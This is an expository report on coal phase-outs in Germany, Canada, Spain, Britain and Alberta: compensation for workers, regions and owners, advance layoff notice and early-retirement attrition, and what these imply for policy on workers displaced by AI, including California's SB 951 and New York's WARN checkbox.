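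| Buying up surplus emission permits | 3–4 |

### What parliament kept

Two laws passed in July 2020 contain most of what the commission promised to regions, companies and workers. They set the 2038 end date and provide money for the regions and an allowance for older workers. They followed the commission's climate terms less closely.

Eight of the commission's 28 voting members had already protested in January 2020, after the federal government and the coal states agreed on their own timetable for closing lignite plants. In *Stellungnahme der ehemaligen Mitglieder der Kommission Wachstum, Strukturwandel und Beschäftigung (KWSB)* (Praetorius, Bandt and colleagues, 2020), they wrote that they had accepted a late end date only because capacity was to fall steadily, with an extra cut in 2025. The new timetable concentrated the closures in 2028 and at the end of 2029, which they calculated would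 add about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030. The government also let a new hard-coal plant, Datteln 4, start up, although the commission had advised against opening any.

In the Bundestag in 2020, the Green politician Oliver Krischer told Merkel that companies, states and employees were getting generous sums, and that climate protection was the only area that departed from the deal (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenographischer Bericht, 169. Sitzung*, 2020). The lignite industry, by contrast, welcomed the bill in a statement to the Bundestag because it followed the commission's essential recommendations.

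These accounts are compatible, since the industry was describing the parts it cared about. Every payment had a defender who still had some power over the government. The state premiers could obstruct the government in the upper house, and the companies could sue. The environmental groups had given up their opposition in exchange for a timetable, so they had little left to bargain with once the report was out. *Overcoming political stalemates* likewise finds that established interests dominated the decisions. It also credits the commission with shifting the national debate from whether to end coal to how, which helped the next government bring forward the phase-out date in the Rhineland.

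As well as relying on parliament, the unions signed collective agreements with the companies, which a later government cannot simply rewrite. RWE's agreement covers about 10,000 employees, rules out closure-related dismissals and runs until 2043 at the latest. According to Tasini, LEAG's is very similar. But suppliers employ an estimated 50,000 people, and only about half of them have a union contract.

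### Canada's task force and Spain's agreement

Canada gave its commission much less to decide. The federal government had already decided to end ordinary coal power by 2030 when it appointed a task force on coal workers in 2018. The head of the Canadian Labour Congress, the main union federation, and an environmentalist from New Brunswick co-chaired the 11-member task force. The group toured coal communities in four provinces and made ten recommendations, including local support centres and a pension bridge for older workers.

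The members could not negotiate the phase-out date or compensation, so the government could act on their advice slowly. In 2022 Canada's environment commissioner, who audits federal climate policy, found that the responsible departments were not prepared to support workers through the transition. The Pembina Institute's *Supporting Workers and Communities in a Coal Phase-out* recommends, among other things, that governments involve every group early and fund the programmes steadily.

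In October 2018, Spain's Socialist government signed an agreement it had negotiated directly with the mining unions and the mine owners' federation. European rules required mines that depended on subsidies to close or repay the money by the end of that year. The agreement offered miners early retirement from the age of 48, gave the others priority for jobs restoring the mine sites, and promised about €250 million for the mining districts. The deal was small and quick because only about a thousand miners and contractors still worked at the private pits.

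In *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (2024), Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino studied the next general election, in April 2019. They compared the change in the governing Socialists' vote in coal-mining municipalities with the change in similar municipalities without mines. The Socialists gained ground in the coal municipalities relative to the others. If the vote would otherwise have moved in parallel in both groups, that difference is the effect of closing the mines with an agreement. Their interviews suggest that the unions' part in negotiating the deal mattered, because the unions could vouch for it to people who distrusted the government.

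The result contradicts the common belief that a government always loses votes where it closes an industry. But people voted six months after the signing, before anyone could tell whether the new jobs would arrive, so the study measures the response to a credible promise. It also cannot separate the effect of the bargaining from that of the pensions, because every coal municipality got both. In Lusatia the money was far greater, but the far-right AfD, which rejects the coal phase-out, kept gaining support. Lusatia had lost most of its industry after German reunification in 1990, so many people there had heard promises of new jobs before.

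### The share that goes to workers

Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive if extended* that governments plan to spend about $209 billion on compensation for ending coal power. They found that 43 countries have a date for ending coal power. Of these, 23 have compensation policies, as does South Africa, which has no end date. They could estimate the compensation in 21 of these 24 countries. The total could range from $163 billion to $258 billion, largely because the aid packages for Indonesia and Vietnam are vague. Germany's share is $66 billion, compared with $2.1 billion for Spain and $1.2 billion for Canada.

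About half the total is international money, most of it for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa. Those countries' agreements don't specify how much goes to whom. Of the rest, 65% is for regional development and 23% is for the companies that own mines and power stations. Unemployment benefits and retraining get 6%, about $6 billion, and only four countries have set aside money for them.

The 6% probably understates what workers receive. Nacke and colleagues sort money by its first recipient, so when a government reimburses a company for severance pay, they count the reimbursement as help to the company. They count the European Union's Just Transition Fund as regional money, although regions may spend it on retraining. They leave out wages that companies pay under collective agreements. Even so, Agora estimates that early retirement makes up only 7 or 8% of the cost in Germany, where the unions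 were unusually strong.

### What Germany's regional fund bought

Germany's €40 billion fund for the coal regions runs until 2038. The states and their municipalities get €14 billion, and the federal government spends the other €26 billion itself, mainly on research, education and transport. European competition rules limit what governments can pay directly to companies, so more of the money goes to public projects. Tasini describes three of the largest projects in Lusatia.

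| Project | Public cost | Jobs expected |
|---|---|---|
| Railway maintenance works, Cottbus | €1 billion | Skilled jobs meant partly for coal workers |
| Lausitz Science Park | €300 million | Up to 10,000 |
| Medical University of Lausitz | €2.1 billion by 2038 | 1,000 |

The railway works comes closest to replacing the jobs the miners are losing. It needs mechanics and electricians, it is near the mines, and it opened its first hall in early 2024, while the mines were still running. The medical university costs about €2 million per position, and few of its jobs will suit someone who has driven an excavator for 25 years, but it will also train doctors for a region that is short of them.

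Nobody yet knows how many jobs the €40 billion fund has created. The German union federation, the DGB, reviewed the spending in 2024 and found that the official evaluation could not show whether approved projects created jobs or how good those jobs were. It proposed recording the number of jobs each applicant promises and checking later whether they exist. Some of the money has gone to renovating schools and public buildings that towns had planned to renovate anyway. Union officials told Tasini that the committee overseeing the federal government's share had never invited them, although the law provides for consultation.

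Even a good evaluation of the fund would not show what happened to the miners. If 1,000 miners lost their jobs and a new research centre hired 1,000 scientists from Berlin and Dresden, employment in the district would not change. The shops might do better, but all the miners would still be out of work. The opposite happened in the Ruhr, where most miners retired in reasonable comfort but unemployment stayed high.

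Regional spending is for people who would get nothing from a payment to miners, such as shopkeepers, suppliers' employees and school-leavers who would once have gone into the mine. A government can reasonably spend heavily on them. Roughly 20,000 people worked directly in German lignite when the commission met. The €40 billion in regional spending comes to €2 million per worker, but hardly any of it is paid to those workers individually.

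### Payments to the owners

Germany used two methods to pay coal companies, and for lignite it negotiated a settlement. The coal commission had recommended this approach, and the government bargained privately with the operators, according to evidence given to the Deutscher Bundestag (2020). They agreed on €2.6 billion for RWE and up to €1.75 billion for LEAG. The European Commission had to approve both payments under state aid rules. It cleared RWE's in December 2023, as DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023) reports, and LEAG's in November 2025.

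About €1.2 billion of LEAG's compensation is for costs that the early closures add or bring forward, chiefly restoring the land, according to European Newsroom. That sum also includes social costs, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes as payments that cover the gap between employees' current income and their later pension or pay from other work. The remaining €550 million or so is for lost earnings. So some of the compensation should reach LEAG's workers, though the announced figures don't show how much.

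Hard coal plants had many owners, so the government held auctions. Owners bid the price per megawatt at which they would close a plant, and the regulator ranked the bids by the carbon dioxide saved per euro. In the first round, in 2020, bids were capped at €165,000 per megawatt, but the winning bids averaged about €66,000. The government paid €317 million to close 4,788 megawatts. The cap fell in later rounds, and owners who waited too long risked having to close without payment.

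Competition among bidders kept the price down. This was not possible with the two lignite companies, because each knew the government needed its agreement. But the lowest bids tend to come from plants that are losing money, and some would have closed anyway. One of the first winners was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015. The ranking of bids did not take into account how a company treated its staff.

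Alberta came closest to attaching conditions about workers. In 2016 the province agreed to pay three power companies C$1.36 billion in annual instalments until 2030, for six generating units that could otherwise have burned coal beyond that year. It calculated the payments from the units' value in the companies' accounts and the share of their remaining life that the ban would cut off. For example, the owner of a unit valued at C$600 million that lost half its remaining years would receive about C$300 million.

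The companies had to stop burning coal by the end of 2030. According to filings by TransAlta, one of the companies, they also had to keep investing in Alberta, maintain a set level of employment there, support the communities around the plants and meet their obligations to affected employees. These terms gave the province some leverage over the companies, but they were looser than the German agreements. A company can keep its total staff in Alberta at the required level while laying off a coal-plant operator and hiring a software engineer in Calgary. Requiring a company to meet its existing obligations also gives nothing new to a worker whose contract promised little. Alberta funded help for individual workers through a separate programme.

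### Did the owners get too much?

Many critics think Germany overpaid the lignite companies. Oei argues in *Germany's Coal Exit Law* that the sums for both operators and regions were too high. Parents for Future (2020), a campaign group, complained to the European Commission that the calculation of LEAG's compensation assumed more coal than the company would ever dig, including coal from a field it did not yet have permission to mine. The group cited the accountants Ernst & Young, who considered a figure about 5% lower plausible. Praetorius and colleagues object in principle to paying for plants that have largely earned back their cost or no longer make money.

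Whether a payment is too high depends on when the plant would have closed without the law. The owner's real loss is the profit it would have made between the legal closing year, $T_0$, and the year it would have closed anyway, $T_1$:

$$L = \sum_{t=T_0}^{T_1} \frac{\pi_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the profit in year $t$, counted from the date of payment, and $r$ is the discount rate. A higher carbon price reduces the loss by lowering each year's profit and by bringing $T_1$ forward. If a plant earns €50 million a year and has to close in 2030, but would otherwise have run for another eight years, its owner loses €400 million before discounting. If the carbon price would have forced it to close after two years anyway, the loss is €100 million, and any payment above that overcompensates the owner. The European carbon price rose steeply after the commission reported, so a payment that looked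 fair in January 2019 could look far too generous two years later.

Germany partly fixed this in the LEAG settlement. It will calculate lost profits by formula when each plant closes, and the €1.75 billion is a ceiling. A Reuters report carried by World Energy lists market conditions, carbon prices and the final closing date among the factors that could change the sum. The European Commission concluded on this basis that LEAG would not be overcompensated. Alberta's method doesn't need a profit forecast, but it pays for a plant's remaining book value even if the plant would have lost money.

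Defenders of the payments reply that the money buys the operators' consent. The European Commission accepted this argument for LEAG, noting that other measures would not have produced an agreement with the operators or such a predictable timetable. In return, RWE and LEAG gave up their right to sue over the phase-out. Germany had reason to value that, because after it sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011, years of litigation ended with the government paying the power companies about €2.4 billion.

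Nacke and colleagues offer some support. Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious closing date also has a compensation policy, and the sums rise with the amount of carbon dioxide the closures avoid. They average $37.5 per tonne, well within the recent range of Europe's carbon price. But this pattern would appear whether governments pay because they have to or because the industry lobbies well. Britain, with few plants left to close, finished on time without a dedicated compensation scheme. In her thesis, *The cost of phasing out coal*, Nacke (2023) notes that critics also worry compensation may prolong the use of coal.

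The argument about consent is more convincing for lawsuits than for votes. A company that signs a waiver cannot sue, but paying RWE does not help a mechanic accept losing his job. The head of the mining union argued instead that if the companies were getting public money for closing early, some of it should go to their employees. For workers, that argument was probably the most useful thing to come from the owners' compensation, and it worked because the union was present when the government set the terms.

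### Who could speak for workers exposed to AI

A commission on AI would have trouble filling the workers' seats. Just under 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). German coal unions, by contrast, were powerful even by German standards, because in coal and steel companies workers hold half the seats on the supervisory board, an independent person chairs it, and the unions have a say in choosing the personnel director. Tasini doubts that other countries could copy the coal commission's results without institutions like these.

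The German union leaders could promise that their members would accept a deal, sign contracts that put it into effect, and threaten to leave if it was bad. If a government appointed a few customer-service agents and junior accountants to a commission, they would know things about the work that no other member did, but they could do none of this because they would represent only themselves.

Some exposed workers are organised. About a third of American public employees, including many clerks and teachers, belong to unions. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a long strike in 2023. Professional bodies might speak for nurses, lawyers or accountants, though they often represent the owners of firms as well as junior staff, who may have the most to lose. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Brookings notes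 that such laws have so far mostly concerned health care, education and creative work. Call-centre agents and bookkeepers have had much less of this protection.

For everyone else, a state could create the representation by law. California set up a council for fast food, an industry with hardly any union contracts, in which employers and workers' representatives can jointly recommend wages and working conditions for the whole industry. A similar board for call centres or insurance offices could negotiate notice periods and severance pay before employers brought in new systems. The fast-food council still depended on an organised party, a large service union that campaigned for it for many years. New York has taken a lighter approach with its FutureWorks Commission, in which business leaders, union leaders and policy experts will recommend ways to protect workers' economic security. Like Canada's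 task force, it can only advise.

State politicians are a less likely substitute than they were in Germany. Brandenburg's premier fought for Lusatia because its voters were concentrated in a few districts and could decide an election. Office workers are spread across every large city, and few think of themselves as belonging to one industry. But there are far more of them, and about three-quarters of American adults fear that AI will lead to job losses, according to Brookings' average across surveys. That is enough to make politicians promise something, but without an organisation to negotiate the details, the promise could easily turn into a fund for regions or companies.

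German unions could claim a share of what the state was paying the coal companies, but an employer that has to wait a few years before using AI keeps its existing equipment and staff, so it has a weak case for compensation. Companies that had built data centres expecting to sell to such employers would have a stronger case. If a government compensated neither, it would have no payments to which it could attach conditions about workers, and it would need another source of money for them, such as the taxes on AI companies that some American politicians have proposed. It could still make permission to deploy a system conditional on an agreement with the affected staff.

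The obstacle is less severe elsewhere. Sweden's largest private-sector union, Unionen, has around 700,000 members, nearly all in white-collar jobs, and many European countries require employers to consult elected staff representatives about new technology. But even a strong union mainly represents people who already have jobs. Young people whom employers are no longer hiring have no workplace where they can elect representatives, and a union may accept a hiring freeze to protect its current members. In the German talks, the regions' representatives had some reason to consider school-leavers, but an AI commission would have to give someone that task.

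## Advance notice: what workers gain from knowing the date

Little of the money in the coal phase-outs went to individual workers, but a public end date gives all of them advance notice, the time between learning that their jobs will end and losing them. Notice can be useful even without payment. A fitter who learns that the power station will close in ten years can look for another job while still earning a wage, take a course, or decide against a bigger mortgage, and a school-leaver can choose a different apprenticeship.

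Advance notice can also do harm. The most employable staff may leave early and make the plant hard to run. An owner has little reason to replace a boiler or train a recruit if the plant will shut before the expense pays off. Workers who cannot easily move have little power to ask for a raise, so their pay may fall years before the closure.

Coal workers learned the phase-out date for their whole industry, often many years in advance. In an ordinary layoff, each worker gets a personal letter a few weeks or months ahead. Economists have much better evidence about the effects of these individual notices than about the effects of announcing a date for a whole industry.

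### Germany before the support began

Between 2015 and 2019, German coal workers knew that the government wanted less coal power, but they had no national end date and no dedicated support. The government had opened a public debate on the future of the electricity market in October 2014. In 2016 it ordered eight lignite generating units into an emergency reserve, one after another, as a step towards permanent closure, and paid their owners confidential sums. Another 33 units shut between 2014 and 2020 without a support package. The allowance for older workers came only with the 2020 law.

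Triantafyllou (2026), in *Earnings lost in the green transition*, used social-security records to follow workers' pay through this period. To isolate the effect of the coal policy, Triantafyllou compared workers along three dimensions. The calculation starts with the change in earnings after 2014 among people who had worked in electricity or coal mining. Subtracting the change for people in other industries in the same districts removes the effect of the local economy. Repeating the exercise in districts without coal power, and subtracting that result as well, removes whatever was happening to the electricity industry nationwide. In simplified form:

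$$\text{Effect} = (\Delta E_{\text{coal}} - \Delta O_{\text{coal}}) - (\Delta E_{\text{other}} - \Delta O_{\text{other}})$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the change in earnings for energy workers and $\Delta O$ is the change for everyone else, calculated separately for coal districts and other districts. If earnings in coal districts grew by 2% for energy workers and 8% for others, a gap of 6 points, and the gap elsewhere was 1 point, the effect would be a loss of 5 points. The actual regression covers all 400 German districts and uses the share of each district's electricity that came from coal, so districts that relied more on coal count for more.

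Triantafyllou found that, relative to other workers, affected workers' annual earnings fell by 8.6% and their days in work by 5.4%, and they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to become unemployed. In the coal districts, energy workers' pay roughly stopped growing after 2014, while pay in other industries kept rising. The records do not show whether someone worked at a coal plant, a wind farm or a grid company, so the averages include many people whose jobs were safe. Coal plant staff probably lost more.

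Daily pay fell most for people in their thirties, those with less education, those who had joined their employer recently and those in occupations that require little experience. Workers in thinly populated districts also did worse. The effect was close to zero for long-serving staff. Triantafyllou takes this as a sign that firms cut back on newer and less protected employees first. Some of those employees had taken their jobs only a few years earlier, and a published closing date might have led them to choose other work.

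Power-station and other electricity workers account for nearly all of the measured loss. The estimates for coal miners are often negative, but they are too imprecise to rule out no loss. The difference may be due to which plants closed. About two thirds of the coal units Germany has retired burned hard coal, which by then was mostly imported, so closing them took little work from German miners. The eight retired lignite units made up only 13% of lignite generation, and most of the mines that supplied them also supplied other units. The last German hard-coal miners were already leaving under the 2007 agreement, which included early-retirement terms.

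Triantafyllou also looked at pay around the first plant closure in each district. Daily pay fell by around 5% for workers who left their employer and by around 2% for those who stayed. Those who left mostly found work in the same industry and district, often at firms with greener jobs and lower pay. Since 2013 operators had been required to notify the regulator at least a year before a closure, so many workers would have expected it, and Triantafyllou treats these figures as only suggestive.

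The 8.6% can't be attributed to the announcement itself, because plants were closing during the same years and there was no comparable set of German plants that closed without warning. But the study is good evidence that workers can start losing money well before a phase-out has a legal end date, and that knowing the general direction of policy did not protect them.

### What a layoff letter is worth

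The best evidence on personal notice comes from Sweden. Swedish law requires one to six months' notice, depending on how long someone has worked for the firm, and many collective agreements for white-collar staff add six months for people over 55 with ten years' service. Workers who get a layoff letter just before turning 55 are much like those who get it just after, so a sudden difference in how the two groups fare is probably due to the longer notice. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for private-sector white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 who received notice between 2005 and 2016.

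| Outcome | Effect of being just over 55 |
|---|---|
| Notice actually received | 2.6 months longer, from a base of 6.7 months |
| Time spent at the old employer | 1.3 months longer |
| Time until a new job | No change |
| Pay in the new job | 6.1% below the old wage instead of 9.3% |
| Earnings in the following calendar year | 11% higher |
| Earnings two years later | No difference |

Extra time in the old job reduced time out of work almost one for one. Over two years, the longer notice was worth 1.6 months' pay. Shorter spells without work account for 59% of that gain, severance payments for 27% and better pay in the new job for 14%.

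Swedish employers that find it costly to keep workers on notice can offer them severance to leave sooner, and workers who value the money more than the time will accept. To separate the effect of time from the effect of money, Cederlöf and colleagues used the fact that, in collective layoffs, workers under 55 got larger payments when many of the colleagues laid off with them were over 55. They estimate that an extra month of notice cut time out of work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7%. A payment worth about a month's salary lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and did not raise later pay.

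Time helped more than money partly because people find jobs more easily while they still have one. For the same amount of searching, employed workers found new jobs at a rate 12 to 29% higher than unemployed workers. Employed workers could also hold out for better pay.

Employers bear a cost. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that a worker's output falls by about a third after the letter arrives, as people search for other jobs and put in less effort. Firms also keep some people longer than their work justifies. The balance for the economy, in months of pay per worker, is:

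$$1.16 - (0.37 \times 1.32) - (0.29 \times 1.32) \approx 0.29$$

The first term is the gain in earnings, excluding severance because it only moves money from the firm to the worker. 1.32 is the number of extra months at the old firm, 0.37 is the share of output lost in each of them, and 0.29 is the monthly cost of delaying the worker's move to a more productive job. The result is positive but has a standard error of 0.35, so the true figure could well be zero. The benefit to workers is much better established than the benefit to the economy.

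The longer notice shortened the gap between jobs but did not prevent a lasting loss of income. Two years after the letter, earnings in both groups were about a quarter below their level in the year before it. A few more months of searching may also help much less when a whole trade is closing, as in British mining.

American evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires private firms with at least 100 full-time staff to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, generally those in which 50 or more people at one site lose their jobs. No federal agency enforces it, so workers have to sue. *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024) estimates that WARN notices cover only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs and discharges.

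Seven states passed their own notice laws between 2003 and 2019, some of which covered smaller firms. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) compares displaced workers in those states with those elsewhere, before and after the laws. The laws raised the share of workers who got more than 30 days' written notice by about four percentage points. For workers who got this notice because of the laws, it reduced the chance of being out of work right after losing their jobs by 4 to 7 points. The reduction was about 9 points for workers with no education beyond high school. The estimated effects on later earnings were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

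The size of these effects is uncertain because they are estimated from only a four-point rise in notice. The standard method for this kind of comparison gave Malik and Rabier an implausible fall in joblessness of more than 70 points, and they used a different method for their main figures.

### Nine years' warning at Ratcliffe-on-Soar

Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, Britain's last coal power station, closed in September 2024. Its workers had known since 2015 that the government meant to end coal power by 2025. According to *End of an Era*, an account by the plant's owner, Uniper, an October 2024 deadline was confirmed in 2020. Workers at Hazelwood, a coal power station in Australia, had about five months' notice of its closure.

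The first five years of that warning went largely unused. According to a case study by the TUC, Britain's union federation, the plant's three unions began planning for the closure in 2020. Even then, some staff did not believe the site would shut, and others thought it was too early to start. The unions spent two years recording the ages and skills of the workforce and then negotiated terms with Uniper. The managers had their own reason to cooperate. The plant had to keep producing electricity until the end, and they could not easily replace people who left in alarm, because it took four years to train a recruit fully.

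Uniper paid for outside training courses and gave people time off to attend them. It offered transfers to its other sites, opened a job centre at the plant and invited other employers to recruit there. Perhaps most usefully, workers could leave early for a new job and still collect their full redundancy pay. Without that option, a technician who got a good offer in March might have had to turn it down or give up a large payment due in September.

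Long notice also left more time for something to disrupt the plan. In 2022 the surge in gas prices nearly bankrupted Uniper, and the German government acquired 99% of its shares. The British unions feared losing the terms they had negotiated. German unions, which they knew through the company's European works council, helped them persuade the new owner to honour the agreement.

The TUC's *Last UK coal plant closes and successfully redeploys the workforce* presents Ratcliffe as a model but acknowledges that the closure led to job losses. It does not report how many people found work or what their new jobs paid. It puts the workforce at 154, Uniper counts 170 employees, and the TUC's case study mentions about 350 staff and contractors. Without a record of what happened to each worker, nobody can compare Ratcliffe with the Swedish or German figures.

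The TUC contrasts the Ratcliffe closure with the abrupt shutdown of the blast furnaces at Port Talbot, a Welsh steelworks, where thousands lost their jobs. It concedes that a plan is easier to carry out at a plant with fewer than 200 workers than at one that dominates the local economy. Ratcliffe's unions had also gained experience from two earlier coal plant closures, at Cottam and West Burton A. The years of warning made the training and transfers possible, but organised workers and a willing employer still had to arrange them.

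### California's retreat from 90 days

American states have begun to apply notice rules to AI, but so far these mostly require employers to disclose its role. The most ambitious attempt was California's Senate Bill 951. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions, which show how much the legislature removed before it became law on 30 September 2026.

| Provision | Early version | Final act |
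|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days | 60 days, as state law already required |
| Size of layoff covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 employees within 30 days, at sites with 75 or more |
| Other jobs with the same employer | Right of first bid, at employers with more than 100 workers | None |
| Dismissal during the notice period | Only for a substantiated cause, at the same employers | No new limit |
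| AI ends hiring for an occupation | Employer must notify the state | State must report on the subject by January 2028 |

The right of first bid would have let workers whose jobs the technology replaced compete for their employer's other openings before outsiders could. The duty to report hiring stops outlasted most of the other provisions. A later draft still required an employer that permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI to tell the state or face a penalty of up to $500 a day. The final act replaced this duty with a study, which may include recommendations for such a rule. This was a significant loss because a fall in entry-level hiring involves no layoffs and so triggers no layoff notice.

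The act adds information to the layoff notice California workers already get, but does not give them more time. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must state the number, occupations and locations of the affected jobs, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system. The notice must carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state will publish quarterly summaries, which could warn other people in the same occupation or help a college decide which courses to drop. The rules are not yet in force, and Giella gives July 2027 as their start date.

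Connecticut's rule is narrower. Since 1 October 2026, employers that file a federal WARN notice there have also had to tell the state's labour department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Boudjalis writes in *Connecticut's New AI Law* that the requirement is part of a broader AI law the governor signed in May.

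### Why employers do not tick the box

In March 2025, New York added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" to the form that employers must file at least 90 days before a mass layoff. Employers that tick it must name the technology. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that no employer mentioned AI in the first year, and that more than 160 companies left the box blank, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI.

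Some employers may be protecting their reputations. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, who sees a real risk for firms that publicly attribute layoffs to AI. Onwards HR is a vendor in this field, but the incentive she describes is plausible. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the form, because the state has not made clear what counts as an AI layoff or whether employers have to answer.

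An honest employer could also struggle to say how far AI caused its layoffs. Suppose a bank merges two departments, gives the remaining staff an AI tool and cuts 60 jobs. The merger alone might have eliminated 40 of those jobs, or the bank might never have merged the departments without the tool. California's phrase "in substantial part" leaves the employer to decide, and an official who wanted to challenge the answer would need to know what the bank would have done without the tool.

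Employers would have more reason to misreport why they are cutting jobs if the reason determined how much notice they owed. Under the early version of SB 951, an employer that blamed AI for a layoff would have owed 90 days' notice, while one that blamed weak demand would usually have owed 60. Requiring the same longer notice for every large layoff would remove that incentive and also help people who lose their jobs for reasons other than AI. Employers could still try to keep layoffs below the size threshold. The Upjohn Institute's *Strategic Firm Behavior and Worker Outcomes under Advance Notice Regulations* describes preliminary evidence from Canada that firms adjust the size of layoffs to avoid longer notice periods.

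### Sixty days or several years

Sixty days' notice is enough time to start looking for a job, but not to train for a different occupation. Ratcliffe's workers had nine years from the first announcement and about four after the date was confirmed. Germany's coal law gave some plants up to 18 years. Notice that long also reaches people who haven't entered the occupation and so wouldn't get a layoff letter, such as a teenager deciding whether to study bookkeeping.

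Most employers could probably give more than 60 days' notice of a particular layoff. A company that wants software to run its call centre has to choose a system, test it and move its customers across, and its managers usually know well before they finish that they will need fewer people. There is little evidence on how much further ahead employers plan. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm counts announced job cuts, told Giella that the employers citing AI in November 2026 included insurers and makers of consumer products, and that these companies tied AI to long-term plans for how they organise work. But an insurer can plan to rely on AI for claims without knowing which claims handlers it will need in 2029, because that depends on systems nobody has built yet.

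Forcing employers to guess would produce false alarms. Fallick and colleagues compared American layoff notices with later payroll records and found that many of the announced cuts did not happen in full, even though employers gave notice only a couple of months ahead. A worker who leaves a secure job because of a mistaken warning loses seniority and perhaps pay.

Governments set the dates for coal phase-outs, so coal companies did not have to guess. An AI deployment schedule could give similar warning. If a law passed in 2027 barred insurers from settling claims without human staff before 2031, claims handlers would know that their work was protected until then. But they would know only the earliest year in which software could take over, whereas coal workers know the latest year in which their plant can run. Some insurers might switch at once in 2031, and others might keep their staff for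 another decade.

Workers would therefore still need a personal letter when their own employer decided to switch. The Swedish surveys suggest that people respond to such letters much more than to general signs of trouble. About 10% of employees were actively looking for work in normal times. The share rose somewhat when the firm first reported that layoffs were coming, and reached around 30% once people received their own notice. The Swedish gains came from extending notice periods that already averaged more than six months, so workers who get only 60 days would probably gain a good deal from a longer period.

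## Shrinking the workforce through retirement and hiring freezes

Advance notice gives workers time to find another job before theirs ends. Attrition, or shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who quit or retire, can make that search unnecessary because nobody has to leave before they want to. It is usually slow, but a government can speed it up by paying older workers to retire early. German hard-coal mining lost nearly 130,000 jobs between 1990 and 2018, with almost no compulsory redundancies from 1997 onward.

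### How the German pits closed

The approach took its later form in 1997, during a public debate about ending coal subsidies quickly. Miners went on strike, formed a human chain more than 100 km long across the Ruhr, and demonstrated in Bonn, then the seat of government. *Coal 2018* (Weberink, 2018), a summary of the mining association's own history, reports that under the compromise that followed, the industry would cut output from 48 to 30 million tonnes by 2005 and lose more than half of its nearly 90,000 workers, but would dismiss nobody for lack of work. One company, RAG, took over all the remaining mines, so a miner whose pit closed could move to another without changing employer.

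In 2007 the federal government, the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Saarland, RAG and the mining union agreed to end subsidised mining in 2018. A review clause let parliament decide in 2012 whether to keep a few mines open for good. While the clause stood, RAG had to plan both for closing and for continuing to mine. Parliament removed it in 2011 because the European Union would approve further subsidies only if the mines definitely closed. The miners lost the chance that some mines would stay open, but they now had a firm closing date seven years ahead.

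The workforce shrank faster as the date approached. The figures for 1990, 2005 and 2018 come from *Daten und Fakten zu Braun- und Steinkohlen* (2021), a report by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. The 1997 figure comes from Weberink, and the others are rounded from the coal industry's statistics.

| Year | Hard-coal mining workforce | Average fall per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
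| 1990 | 133,498 | |
| 1997 | just under 90,000 | 6% |
| 2005 | 38,528 | 10% |
| 2007 | about 32,800 | 8% |
| 2010 | about 24,200 | 10% |
| 2014 | about 12,100 | 16% |
| 2018 | 4,125 | 24% |

Early retirement made this speed possible. The law that put the 2007 agreement into effect, *Gesetz zur Finanzierung der Beendigung des subventionierten Steinkohlenbergbaus zum Jahr 2018* (2007), provided for an early-retirement payment called Anpassungsgeld, or adjustment allowance. Underground workers could get it from age 50 and surface workers from 57, if they lost their jobs to a closure or rationalisation by the end of 2022. They received it for up to five years, until payments from the miners' pension scheme began. The federal government paid at most two thirds of the cost, and the coal states paid the rest.

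These ages help explain why a date eleven years away suited the union. Underground miners who were at least 39 in 2007 would be 50 or older in 2018, so they could go straight from the pit to the bridge. The 2022 cut-off extended this to men who had been 35 in 2007, if RAG could employ them for a few more years closing down the sites. Surface workers needed to have been at least 42 in 2007. Only people below these ages had to find another career.

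Workers who accepted these terms could end up with a smaller pension. Research staff at the Bundestag described a worker who left at about 57, drew the allowance for five years and took a pension at 62. His pension would be 10.8% lower because he claimed it early.

When older miners retired, younger miners from other pits took over their jobs. Saarland stopped mining early, in June 2012, after its mine set off an earthquake that damaged more than 250 buildings. Hundreds of its miners transferred to the pit at Ibbenbüren, several hundred kilometres to the north, which stayed open until 2018. They kept their jobs, but many had to move house or see their families only at weekends.

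### What it cost to keep the pits open

RAG could wait for its workers to grow older only because the government covered its losses. The 2007 law set aside up to €13.9 billion of federal money for 2009 to 2019, starting at €1.7 billion a year and falling to €0.8 billion. Most of it paid RAG the difference between its production costs and the price of imported coal, and some paid for closing the mines. The federal share of the early-retirement allowance came to only about €1.06 billion from 2009 to 2018. Umweltbundesamt includes this share and the cost of draining Ruhr land that has sunk because of mining, and puts the subsidy to hard-coal mining from 2009 to 2019 at over €15.5 billion. Godinho cites an estimate of €38 billion for the phase-out, which covers a longer period. Public support since 1958 adds up to €152 billion, according to *The road ahead for Europe’s coal regions during a just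 transition*, published by EURACOAL, the European coal industry's association.

So the government spent about €13 on keeping the mines open and then closing them for every euro it spent on the bridge to retirement. The federal ceiling per miner rose from about €64,000 in 2010 to about €228,000 in 2018, partly because of closure costs.

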